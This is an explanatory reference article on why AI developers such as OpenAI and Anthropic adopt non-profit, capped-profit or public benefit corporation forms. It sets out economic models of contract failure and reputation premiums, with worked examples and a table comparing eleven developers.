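# Why AI developers become non-profit, capped-profit or for-profit, and whether the choice matters

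## What forms can an AI developer take?

An AI developer is an organization that trains AI models and offers them to others, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude. Its legal form determines who owns any surplus, who chooses the directors and who can take them to court. Most technology firms become ordinary for-profit companies, but several leading AI developers chose other forms. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity and later added a company that capped investors' returns. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, is a public benefit corporation, and a trust elects most of its board. Elon Musk's xAI took a similar public-benefit status in 2023 and dropped it about a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety.

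Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, connect all three departures from the norm to the safety concern that pressure for returns could push a company to release AI systems that harm the public. These developers also need a great deal of money. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round in March 2026, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). A charity has no shares to sell to raise such a sum.

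Any of these structures has to settle who may receive the profits, how much they may receive, and who controls the company. Control belongs to whoever appoints the board of directors, the small group that hires and fires the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. In a simple company, shareholders have both profits and control in proportion to their shares, but the two can easily be separated. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the shares and Microsoft held roughly 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Yet the Foundation appoints every director of the company.

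### Non-profits

A non-profit has no owners. It may charge for its services and earn more than it spends, but it may not pay the surplus out to the people who control the organization. Economists call this rule the *non-distribution constraint*. A non-profit can still pay its staff, sometimes very well, and spend a surplus on buildings, research or computers. It can take gifts, grants and loans, but it cannot offer an investor a share of future profits.

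A charitable non-profit commits itself to a stated purpose in exchange for tax exemption and other advantages. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) describes this commitment as in effect a contract with the states of California and Delaware. Everything the non-profit owns is a charitable asset, so its directors must use it for the stated purpose. They may exchange these assets for others only at fair value. When OpenAI reorganized, California's attorney general agreed not to object on the understanding that the terms were financially fair to the non-profit.

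The state attorney general is mainly responsible for holding a charity's directors to account. Unlike a company, a charity has no shareholders who can sue the directors if they suspect misconduct, and its beneficiaries may be as scattered as "all of humanity". In California, the attorney general supervises charities and protects their assets, including charities from other states that do business there, as the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out. The memorandum requires OpenAI's non-profit to give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control of the company or a change to the company's mission. The non-profit must also reimburse the reasonable cost of any experts the attorney general hires to review such a change.

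The strength of this protection depends on what the officials can find out and how firmly they are willing to act. Frazier doubts that state attorneys general still have the resources or the political will to hold companies to account, and would prefer a federal charter for leading AI laboratories. The memorandum gives this doubt some support, because the attorney general relied solely on information and promises from OpenAI, and reserved his rights in case they proved wrong.

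### Ordinary companies

An ordinary for-profit company belongs to its shareholders, who elect the directors and share in the profits. In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, directors may weigh the interests of workers, customers or the public only so far as this advances the shareholders' financial interests, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC* (2026). A board can therefore spend heavily on safety testing if it believes that a disaster would cost the company more, but it cannot openly sacrifice shareholders' money for the public's sake.

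The most influential shareholders in young companies are usually venture capital firms, which invest in risky startups in return for a stake. Fan and Nguyen write that these investors usually take seats on the board and receive preferred shares, which come with extra rights such as vetoes over major decisions. They can end up with almost complete control. In one court case that Fan and Nguyen cite, the venture firm Sequoia ended up with 60% of the startup NetScaler and the founder with 3%.

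Founders with enough bargaining power can keep control of a company by holding a class of shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta this way, though his share of its capital is much smaller than his share of its votes. So two companies with the same legal form can be controlled by very different people, and an investor may have a claim on a large part of the profits but almost no say in decisions.

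### Public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a type of for-profit company that Delaware has allowed since 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the company's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. The directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's stated benefit is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...".

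The form puts no limit on profits and does not change who elects the board. It also assigns no weights to the three interests, so the duty to balance them is hard to breach. A director satisfies it by making an informed, disinterested decision that is not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

Delaware's Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, first ruled on these duties on July 29, 2026. A private PBC had raised money from two existing investors on terms that would increase their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, mainly arguing that the committee of directors handling the deal had not properly tested the market for a better offer. In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. The court held that directors of a PBC have no such single goal,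 and dismissed the claims. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that well-informed boards without conflicts of interest should have significant protection.

This protection applies equally to a board that turns down a high bid for the sake of its mission and to one that gives the mission little weight, provided its decision has some rational basis. The plaintiffs in the 2026 case complained about money, and no earlier Delaware ruling had dealt with PBC directors' duties, so a complaint that directors neglected the public benefit was still untested.

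Few people could bring such a complaint. The public cannot, because the statute gives the mission's beneficiaries no claim against the directors. Shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a company listed on a national stock exchange, at least $2 million worth of stock if that is less. OpenAI is unlisted, and at its November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion a 2% stake would cost about $25 billion. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq that month, and at its November 20 closing price of $88.91 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), about 22,500 shares would be enough.

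A PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its stated benefit. It need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it to. Anthropic thought PBC status too weak to rely on alone. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this status permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to anyone outside the company for doing so.

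A public benefit corporation (PBC) can add stricter terms to its charter, so two PBCs may hold their directors to quite different standards. OpenAI's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. The name can also be confusing, since in Californian law a "public benefit corporation" is a kind of charity, while Nevada, where xAI incorporated, calls its version of the for-profit form a "benefit corporation".

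### Capped profits, purpose trusts and special shares

In a capped-profit company, investors and employees agree, in the contract that governs the company, that their returns will stop at a fixed multiple of what they put in. Anything above that goes to a non-profit. No statute creates this type of company. Suppose an investor puts in $10 million under a cap of 20 times. If the investor's share of the profits eventually comes to $500 million, the investor keeps $200 million and the non-profit receives $300 million. If the share comes to $150 million, the cap has no effect. How much the cap limits returns therefore depends on the size of the multiple, and the Future of Life Institute complained that OpenAI's multiple was not transparent.

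The cap limits only investors' returns, so investors could in principle accept one and still elect the whole board. At OpenAI they did not elect the board, because the non-profit controlled the capped company. A separate clause in the operating agreement, which Frazier quotes, also put the duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Not For Private Gain, a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to protect OpenAI's charitable purpose, treats this clause as very important and points out that an ordinary PBC would owe no enforceable duty to put the mission above everything else. The cap and the clause were both contract terms, so the parties could remove them by replacing the contract, and OpenAI gave up the cap in its 2025 reorganization.

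Other legal devices affect control but not profits. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named people, who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust serves a goal and has no beneficiary in the usual sense, so its founding document must specify who may enforce it and who may change it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock that lets its trustees elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, states that this stock carries no economic rights and describes the trustees as financially disinterested, meaning they do not profit when the share price rises.

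Special shares can also separate control from financial stake without a trust. The OpenAI Foundation's right to appoint the board comes from its Class N stock, which is separate from its 26% stake, so it could sell most of its ordinary shares and still choose the directors. Anthropic also has a Class N stock, but business partners hold it and it carries no general vote. Anthropic's seven co-founders have a special share of their own, with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) likens the co-founders' arrangement to those that keep founders in charge of other technology companies.

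A nonprofit's right to appoint a company's directors is a weaker check on the company if the same people sit on both boards. When OpenAI reorganized, every Foundation director except the chair of its safety committee also sat on the company's board. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* criticized the overlap. OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would sit only on the Foundation's board.

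### What a buyer can and cannot check

Legal form matters most to customers when they cannot protect themselves, which depends on what they can check. Economists sort goods on this basis, although a single product often has qualities of several kinds. Customers can judge the quality of a *search good* before they buy it. For an AI model, they can check the price and the length of the documents it accepts. The quality of an *experience good* becomes clear through use. A software team, for example, will learn within a few weeks whether a coding assistant fixes more bugs than it creates. The economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods from experience goods in 1970.

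Three years later Michael Darby and Edi Karni added the *credence good*, whose quality the buyer cannot fully judge even after using it. Car repair is an example, since a motorist who pays for a new part seldom knows whether the old one had failed. Similarly, customers cannot tell from using an AI developer's product whether the developer keeps its promise to leave their conversations out of its training data, because they get the same answers either way.

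*Non-contractible quality* is quality that matters to the buyer but cannot be written into an enforceable contract. This is a separate difficulty that can arise even when the buyer sees the quality clearly. A hospital that buys an AI system to summarize patients' records can agree on a price, a response time and a maximum number of outages, but it would struggle to draft a clause requiring good judgment about which details a doctor needs. If the summaries got worse after an update, the whole staff might notice and still be able to prove little in court.

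*Third-party harm* falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller, such as the victims when a criminal uses a model to write convincing fraudulent emails. Better information for buyers does not help here, because the model does what the criminal wants. Even honest buyers have little reason to police harm to strangers, and some prefer a model that refuses fewer requests.

### Eleven developers compared

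The table below shows the form, control and funding of eleven developers in December 2026. Founders control most of the large ordinary companies. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent, and Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta. Musk's rocket company SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, and he has about 82% of SpaceX's votes, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk To Merge SpaceX, Tesla*. SpaceX has moved its incorporation to Texas, where a company can limit certain lawsuits to shareholders with at least 3% of its stock, a stake worth about $60 billion at SpaceX.

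Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines are startups led by former OpenAI executives. The Allen Institute for AI and LawZero are research non-profits. Apertus is an openly available language model built jointly by Swiss public institutions rather than by a company. The last column gives the date of the facts in each row, since private developers in particular can change their investors and terms quickly.

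| Developer | Form | Who controls it | Main funding | Facts as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC with a non-profit parent | OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes all directors | Private share sales: $122 billion in March 2026, about $11 billion more in November | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | PBC, listed on Nasdaq | Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board; co-founders hold 50.1% of general votes | Share sales: about $117 billion from its listing and a private sale alongside it | November 2026 |
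| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed company | Alphabet, where Page and Brin hold most votes | Alphabet's revenue, mainly from advertising | 2025 |
| Meta | Ordinary listed company | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes | Its own revenue, mainly from advertising | 2025 |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary listed company | Elon Musk, with about 82% of SpaceX's votes | SpaceX's resources; a $20 billion round around the time of the merger | October 2026 |
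| Safe Superintelligence | Ordinary private company | Voting terms not public; co-founder Ilya Sutskever is chief executive | Venture capital | 2025 |
| Thinking Machines | Private PBC | Voting terms not public; co-founder Mira Murati is chief executive | Venture capital | 2025 |
| Allen Institute for AI | Non-profit | Its own board | Money from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his estate; research grants | 2025 |
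| LawZero | Non-profit | Its own board; the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded it | Philanthropic donations | 2025 |
| Apertus | Public research project | Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, with the national supercomputing center | Swiss public funds | 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Ordinary private company in China | Founder Liang Wenfeng | Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer; a $12 billion outside round reportedly close in October 2026 | Control 2025; funding October 2026 |

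## Why would a founder choose a form that limits profit?

A founder who chooses a non-profit or a capped-profit company gives up money they could have kept by doing the same work in an ordinary company. Generosity can explain some of these choices, but economists have mostly asked whether a limit on profit could benefit even a founder who cares only about personal gain. They usually answer that it could if customers, staff or donors would otherwise expect the founder to cheat them and would pay less or stay away.

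### Contract failure

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the best-known version of this answer in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). He argued that competition between profit-seeking firms serves buyers well when buyers can compare offers, agree clearly on product and price, and check afterwards whether the seller kept the bargain. When buyers can't do these things, a seller can quietly lower quality and keep the saving. Hansmann called this contract failure. The managers of a non-profit can lower quality too, but they have less reason to, because the non-distribution constraint stops them from paying themselves the saving. Buyers who understand this will prefer the non-profit.

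*Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) recounts one of Hansmann's main examples, the nursing home. Residents are often too frail to judge their care, complain or move elsewhere, and the insurer that pays the bill has less at stake than they do. Day care is similar, since the parent pays and only the child sees what happens. Hansmann accepted that non-profits, though easier to trust in such cases, give their managers little to gain from cutting waste or responding quickly to demand. An ordinary company should therefore do better where buyers can protect themselves.

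Hansmann argued that hidden quality alone does not explain why founders choose the non-profit form. Patients can seldom judge a medicine's quality, yet in 1980 he saw no non-profit drug makers. He attributed this to patients buying medicines in small, separate purchases, which makes it easy to switch products. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot subscription, which costs little and which a customer can cancel within a month, but it would apply less well to a hospital that has built its records system around one model. Hwang and Lund point out that non-profit drug makers have since appeared, including the generic manufacturer Civica, contrary to what Hansmann's reasoning about small purchases would predict.

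Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, objected that the theory confuses donors with customers. A donor who pays for meals in a distant country never sees anyone eat them, and so depends heavily on the charity's honesty. Customers at least receive something for their money, and Ellman argued that non-profits built around customers solve a different problem for them. The distinction matters for AI because a developer's source of money can change. OpenAI began as a charity funded by donations, and now relies on customers and on investors who negotiate their own terms.

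### The founder's choice, step by step

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, turned Hansmann's idea into a small model with one founder, one buyer and one product. The founder first chooses between an ordinary company and a non-profit. The buyer then pays a price P for a product of promised quality Q. After being paid, the founder chooses the actual quality, q, and delivers the product. Quality is non-contractible, so the buyer cannot sue over a poor product even if the shortfall is obvious.

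Producing quality q costs c(q), and each further unit of quality costs more than the one before. The owner of an ordinary company keeps the surplus, P − c(q), as income. The founder of a non-profit has to spend it inside the organization on benefits such as better offices, longer holidays and a lighter workload, which Glaeser and Shleifer call *perquisites*. In their model, a dollar of perquisites is worth only a fraction d of a dollar of cash to the founder, because cash could have bought the same things or something better. Both kinds of founder also suffer a non-monetary loss of b, such as a damaged reputation or a bad conscience, for every unit by which quality falls short of the promise.

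Once the buyer has paid, skimping can no longer change P. One more unit of quality then takes its extra cost, written c'(q), out of the company owner's income, and spares the owner b. The owner raises quality until the two are equal:

c'(q) = b

In a non-profit the same unit of quality uses up money that was worth only a fraction d to the founder. The founder therefore goes on until d × c'(q) = b, or

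c'(q) = b/d

Since d is less than 1, b/d is larger than b, so the non-profit delivers higher quality. This holds even if the non-profit's founder is no kinder than the company's owner, because the founder gains less from skimping on quality.

Buyers foresee this and offer a non-profit a higher price. Glaeser and Shleifer assume that the price is P = z − m(Q − q), where z is what buyers would pay for a product of the promised quality Q, m is how much they value each unit of quality, and q is the quality they expect, which in equilibrium is the quality they get.

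To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that c(q) = q²/2, so that c'(q) = q, and let b = 1, d = 0.5, Q = 3 and m = 4. The ordinary company then delivers a quality of 1 and the non-profit a quality of 2. The table shows the founder's payoff for two values of z.

| | Company, z = 12 | Non-profit, z = 12 | Company, z = 20 | Non-profit, z = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality delivered | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
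| Price | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Cost of production | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Surplus | 3.5 | 6 | 11.5 | 14 |
| Value of the surplus to the founder | 3.5 | 3 | 11.5 | 7 |
| Cost of the broken promise | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Founder's payoff | 1.5 | 2 | 9.5 | 6 |

The founder does better with the profit limit at z = 12, equally well with or without it at z = 13, and much better without it at z = 20. Being trusted raises the price by 4 and production costs by 1.5, and makes the broken promise hurt 1 less, for a net gain of 3.5 at any z. In return, the founder gives up half the surplus, which is 3 at z = 12 and 7 at z = 20. The founder's character and costs are the same in both cases. The model has only one unit for sale, so a larger z means a more valuable market. A founder who sensibly accepted a profit limit in a small market will therefore want to drop it when the market grows, and Glaeser and Shleifer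 conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a non-profit.

Even at z = 12, the non-profit is a crude remedy. If a court could hold the founder to the promised quality of 3, buyers would pay 12, production would cost 4.5, and the founder would earn 7.5 instead of 2.

The result also depends on how much buyers value the hidden quality, m. At z = 12 the founder does better with a non-profit only if m is above about 3.7, and at z = 20 only if it is above about 6.3. (The paper's second proposition, as printed, reverses this condition, but its appendix and the text after the proposition have it right.) The condition may not hold for AI safety, since buyers may pay nothing extra to prevent harm to third parties. A selfish founder has no reason to accept a limit on profit for the sake of hidden quality that buyers do not value. In the example, if m is zero and z = 12, the founder earns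 9.5 as a company and 4 as a non-profit.

A founder with a stronger conscience or a more fragile reputation keeps the profit limit for longer, though only slightly longer in this example. If b, which measures how much the founder cares about broken promises, rises from 1 to 1.5, the non-profit delivers the full promised quality, and the point at which the founder would rather run a company moves from z = 13 to z = 14.25.

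The commitment works only if the founder cannot collect the high price as a non-profit, then convert it into a company and take the money out. Glaeser and Shleifer thought American law made non-profit status "a pretty credible commitment" because a converted firm faces restrictions on how it may use the old profits. One such restriction is the rule that OpenAI's charitable assets could change hands only at fair value. That rule protects what the non-profit has already earned but does much less to stop a founder from keeping future profits. A buyer who expects a growing developer to convert therefore has less reason to pay for its promise today.

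### Are non-profit managers really more trustworthy?

*Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, disputes the theory's basic premise. It argues that both non-profit and for-profit sellers will cheat on quality, because doing so saves effort as well as money, and a non-profit's managers can benefit from the saved effort as much as anyone else. Buyers who cannot tell good products from bad will pay only a low price, which drives every seller down to the lowest quality. The non-profit label does not prevent this, because dishonest sellers can adopt it too, and inefficient ones give up little by doing so.

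The strength of this objection depends on whether quality mainly takes money or the founder's own labor. If quality in the worked example depended entirely on the founder's labor, the non-profit would deliver 1, the same as the company, and its advantage would disappear. If quality mainly takes money, the advantage survives. An AI developer's spending on safety tests goes mostly to computers and salaries, so the objection is probably weaker there than in a small nursing home where the manager also does the caring. The point about labels is harder to answer. In the basic model, buyers know everything about the founder except what a court would enforce. If they must also guess whether the founder is honest, they learn less from a form that a dishonest founder can easily copy.

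Staff and donors may want reassurance as well as buyers. Glaeser and Shleifer apply the same logic to staff who develop skills that only one employer can use, such as the actors of a repertory theater, and who fear that the owner will later cut their pay. It applies most strongly to donors, who rarely have a contract and cannot take their money back. Glaeser and Shleifer call the need for donations probably the most important reason to choose the non-profit form. They also expect donations to dwindle as a non-profit finds other income, because a gift to a rich organization does little to change how it behaves.

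Tax relief is a weak explanation for why founders choose to limit profit. Glaeser and Shleifer note that the Sierra Club and other American non-profits are older than the country's income tax. Independent certification, competition and a seller's reputation can also reassure buyers, and can sometimes make a profit limit unnecessary.

### Adding a cap

Glaeser and Shleifer compare only ordinary companies and non-profits. This reference extends their model to a capped-profit company. The founder keeps the surplus in cash up to a cap and gets nothing from any money above it. As before, breaking a promise lowers the founder's payoff by b per unit, and exceeding the promise brings no reward.

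In the same example, with z = 12 and a cap of 3, the surplus would be 3.5 even if buyers expected the quality of an ordinary company and paid only 4. The founder could not keep the 0.5 above the cap, so they would spend it on quality to lose less by breaking the promise. Buyers would then expect more and pay more, and the surplus above the cap would grow. Eventually buyers pay 12 for the full promised quality of 3. Production costs 4.5, the founder keeps 3, and the remaining 4.5 goes to the non-profit. The founder's payoff of 3 is higher than the 2 from a non-profit or the 1.5 from an ordinary company.

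A cap of 100 has no effect because the price can never exceed 12. The founder behaves like the owner of an ordinary company, delivers a quality of 1 and earns 1.5. Between these extremes, the outcome can depend on trust. With a cap of 5, buyers who expect full quality will pay 12 and receive it, while buyers who expect a quality of 1 will pay 4 and receive that. A cap above 7.5, which is what the founder would earn by keeping the whole promise, changes nothing.

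Market growth affects a capped-profit company differently from a non-profit. At z = 20, a cap of 3 leaves the founder with 3, while an ordinary company would bring 9.5, so the founder has a strong motive to escape the cap. But a cap of 11 would again produce full quality and would pay the founder 11. In this model, the best response to a growing market is to raise the cap rather than remove it. Choosing the right cap is difficult because the founder has to set it before knowing how large the market will become, and may set it so low that it leads to a fight or so high that it has no effect.

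The result also depends on money above the cap being worthless to the founder. If the founder can instead turn some of it into perquisites at the same rate of 50 cents on the dollar, quality falls back to 2, the non-profit's level, and the founder's payoff rises to 3.5. The founder gains and the buyer loses, so somebody has to check that money above the cap actually reaches the non-profit.

### What a limit costs

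The model leaves out the need to raise money and hire people, though difficulty doing so may be the main drawback of a profit limit in AI. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss (2026) asks whether each feature of OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures changes what the company does, and whether it does so without driving away the capital and talent the company needs. Weiss concludes that the most visible versions struggle to do both.

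The clearest problem with limiting profit is that it makes capital harder to raise. Most startups fail, so an investor relies on a few enormous successes. If an investor puts $10 million into each of ten startups and loses everything in nine of them, the tenth has to return ten times the stake just to recover the $100 million. If the tenth has capped returns at five times, the investor is certain to lose money overall. Hwang and Lund note that venture investors usually look for about a tenfold return. OpenAI's first cap, at a hundred times the investment, was so far above this that it would rarely have limited returns. It would therefore have cost investors little, but it would also have done little to protect the public.

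Limiting profit can also make it harder to hire. Startups usually give employees shares, which lets them compete for staff with companies such as Google that can afford much larger salaries. A cap limits the value of those shares, and a pure non-profit has none to offer. The developer must then pay more in cash or find people who will accept less.

A cap can also change the owners' attitude to risk. An investor's share might be worth $150 million if the company takes a cautious path, while a bolder path offers an even chance of $500 million or nothing. The bolder path is worth $250 million on average without a cap, but only $100 million if returns are capped at $200 million, so the capped investor prefers caution. Weiss concludes that capped owners will oppose strategies, including strict safety standards, that give up value now for larger gains later.

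Whether that conclusion holds depends on what kind of investment safety is. If a developer delays a product for years to earn the public's trust, it is making a long-term bet, and investors with capped returns have little reason to wait for it. Spending money to avoid a ruinous accident is more like buying insurance. Capped investors might well approve of that, because they have as much to lose as anyone and less to gain from taking the risk. The cap will hardly affect investors whose returns are still far below it, either way.

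Weiss raises another doubt that applies even to a low cap. Some of the most important investors in AI are large technology companies, which often invest for strategic reasons, such as early access to a new technology, a market for their own products, or a close look at a possible partner. Other owners can profit through side deals, for example if a business connected to them sells services to the developer. A cap on dividends and share gains doesn't limit any of these benefits, so in the terms of the model, money above the cap is still worth something.

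Control by outsiders has its own weaknesses. Directors without a financial stake may have no conflicts of interest but know less than the founders about what the company is building, which makes dangers harder for them to spot. Their formal powers may also count for little against an investor who supplies the money or the computers. Weiss sees little need for special legal forms to protect conscientious directors, because an ordinary company's board is already free to spend on safety and courts rarely second-guess it. But that freedom doesn't make a careless board change course, which is what a profit limit is meant to do.

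### Purpose as a rival explanation

Hwang and Lund instead ask why many non-profits survive for generations, often in industries where buyers can easily judge the product. Managers of any large organization may be lazy, extravagant or mistaken, and economists call the resulting losses *agency costs*. In an ordinary company, shareholders guard against these losses by watching the managers and voting out bad directors. A non-profit has no shareholders, so we would expect it to be badly run and eventually lose to its competitors.

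The examples are hard to fit to Hansmann's theory. A charitable foundation owns 99.9% of the German car-parts maker Mahle. Non-profits own the furniture retailer IKEA and control the brewer Carlsberg, and a trust holds most of the votes at the American chocolate company Hershey. People buying these companies' products don't need a non-profit to reassure them. Hwang and Lund argue that even in the industries Hansmann wrote about, buyers now have rankings, reviews and accreditation, and that patients seem to choose a hospital for its location, its doctors and their insurance cover rather than its legal form.

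Hwang and Lund argue instead that a clear purpose can do much of what shareholders do in other companies. It can guide managers' priorities. Their example is Patagonia, an outdoor clothing company whose owners handed it over to environmental causes. When growth began to increase its environmental damage, managers guided by the company's stated aim of saving the planet expanded repairs and sales of used clothing, although they knew this would reduce sales of new products. A purpose also gives staff and other supporters a standard for judging managers and a reason to resist those who depart from it.

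The third effect, on motivation, matters most for the comparison with Glaeser and Shleifer. Hwang and Lund draw on research suggesting that people work harder for a cause they believe in, and that large bonuses can weaken that commitment. Employees are more willing to give extra effort, and may accept lower pay, if they know that shareholders will not take the gains. Hwang and Lund report that OpenAI used its mission to recruit leading researchers away from better-paying companies such as Facebook and Google. If that is right, savings on pay make up for part of the profit given up. In that case, the non-distribution constraint reassures workers more than customers, even when customers can judge the product perfectly.

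The evidence for this account is suggestive. Hwang and Lund cite a study of nearly 500,000 people in 429 firms, which found better financial and stock-market results in firms with a clear and authentic purpose. But firms with a stock price have shareholders, so the study supports the value of purpose but doesn't show that a non-profit form provides it. Success may also make a purpose easier to believe in, which would produce the same correlation. A list of famous foundation-owned companies also leaves out any that failed. Hwang and Lund call the evidence on success anecdotal and do not claim that non-profits are more efficient in general.

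Founders may also have had other motives. Work by Hansmann and the economist Steen Thomsen, which Hwang and Lund discuss, suggests that a foundation lets a founder's wishes govern the company after the founder dies. In Denmark, where foundations are especially common, the founder's gift of shares could also avoid inheritance and wealth taxes. These motives could explain why founders chose the form, but not why the companies later did well.

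Hwang and Lund's category is also broad enough to include Anthropic, which they count as a "nonprofit enterprise" because of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, although its shareholders' returns are uncapped. Anthropic's success would therefore be evidence for a strong purpose or for insulated control, but would not show whether limiting profit helps. Hwang and Lund accept that a benefit corporation can gain similar advantages if it keeps shareholders from intervening, which implies that a founder could have the benefits of purpose without capping profit.

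### What the theories predict for AI

Under contract failure theory, a developer should gain most from a profit limit when customers cannot check things they care about, such as whether it keeps their conversations private, and when leaving would be hard. A company that sells coding assistants should have little use for a limit, because customers can largely judge the product by using it. The same developer often sells to both kinds of customer under a single legal form, so it is hard to tell from the theory which form it should choose. The theory also implies that customers notice the form and pay more for it. If a developer dropped its limit without losing customers or having to cut prices, that would be evidence that the limit had never reassured them.

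Glaeser and Shleifer's model suggests that an AI developer will begin as a non-profit while it depends on gifts and has little to sell, then loosen or drop the limit on profit when its product becomes valuable. Founders with strong convictions should keep the limit longer, though not indefinitely if enough money would sway them. In the model, a selfish founder has reason to protect only the people whose trust brings in money, which leaves third parties exposed to harm. Such a founder could also have reason to protect third parties if staff who care about them would otherwise leave or demand higher pay.

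On Weiss's account, the need for capital is the main factor. Frontier developers will find that strict limits deter too much investment, and the limits that survive will be loose enough for investors to accept. The largest backers will want influence and access, which a cap does not restrict. A developer that needs little outside money should be able to keep a strict limit, but may be too small to have much effect.

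Hwang and Lund's theory, by contrast, implies that growth need not destroy an organization's purpose if that purpose makes it more productive. A developer with a credible mission should keep an advantage in recruiting for as long as people believe in the mission. The danger is that profits visibly begin to outrank the mission. Staff would then probably react before customers do, by leaving, protesting or asking for higher pay.

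The theories also disagree about pay. Glaeser and Shleifer expect a non-profit to spend part of its surplus on its own staff, through better conditions, wages and benefits, while Hwang and Lund expect committed staff to work for less. Comparing the salaries and shares of similar AI staff at developers that limit profit and those that don't could help show which effect is stronger, if the comparison allowed for how rich each developer was.

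OpenAI gave up its profit cap in 2025, after its revenue had grown enormously. This fits the sequence in Glaeser and Shleifer's model, but it fits Weiss's account equally well, because the company also needed far more money from investors. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether the founders wanted a larger share of the profits for themselves or the investors refused to invest without a larger share of their own.

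## Can reputation and consumer monitoring replace a profit limit?

In Glaeser and Shleifer's model the founder sells only once, so buyers who discover poor quality can't respond by refusing to buy again. But AI developers sell the same service month after month, and a founder who skimps on quality today may lose customers next year. That risk could keep even a greedy founder honest without any limit on profit. Economists who studied this concluded that it works only if the seller earns more than a normal profit, because otherwise the seller would lose nothing when customers left.

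### Why honesty needs a profit

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied a market where no court enforces promises about quality and managers care only about money. Buyers cannot judge the product before they buy it, but they tell each other at once when a seller has cheated, and nobody buys from that seller again. This threat fails if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of producing good quality, because an honest seller then earns no extra profit on future sales and loses nothing when customers leave. Cheating brings one period of extra profit, so every seller cheats, buyers foresee it, and sellers end up offering only the lowest quality.

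Sellers will keep quality high if the price is far enough above cost that they would rather go on earning this premium than make a one-time gain by cutting quality. Klein and Leffler liken the premium to "protection money" that buyers pay for honest treatment. Buyers who understand this will distrust a seller who promises high quality at a low price, because that seller has too little to lose. By the same reasoning, free users of a chatbot have little power over its developer unless they might subscribe later, bring in advertising revenue or influence paying customers.

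Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, analyzed the size of the premium. Suppose that good quality costs cH per unit, poor quality costs cL, and the price is p. An honest seller earns p − cH in every period. If the interest rate is r per period, the premiums from the next period onwards are worth (p − cH)/r today. A seller who cheats saves cH − cL and, if buyers are sure to notice, loses all those premiums. Honesty therefore pays if

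p − cH ≥ r(cH − cL)

Buyers often fail to notice. In an earlier version of the article, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), Shapiro allowed for qualities that are hard to detect even after purchase, and gave safety features as an example. The *detection probability*, λ, is the chance per period that outsiders notice a fall in quality. A seller who cheats now loses the future premiums only with probability λ, so the expected loss is λ(p − cH)/r, and the condition becomes

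p − cH ≥ (r/λ)(cH − cL)

The same condition holds for a seller who plans to cheat in every period until someone notices, because each period offers the same saving and the same risk of being caught.

The table shows the premium for an interest rate of 10% per period, if good quality costs 100 and poor quality costs 80.

| Detection probability per period (λ) | Average wait until buyers notice | Premium needed | Price |
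|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 period | 2 | 102 |
| 0.1 | 10 periods | 20 | 120 |
| 0.01 | 100 periods | 200 | 300 |

The premium grows so quickly because a seller who cuts quality can expect to keep the savings for a long time before losing anything. Buyers may not be willing to pay it. If they value good quality at 150 more than poor quality, and the poor product sells for 80, they will pay at most 230 for the good one. They would accept the price of 120 at λ = 0.1, but not the price of 300 at λ = 0.01. Klein and Leffler accept that nobody will supply good quality in such a case, even though buyers would gladly pay its production cost.

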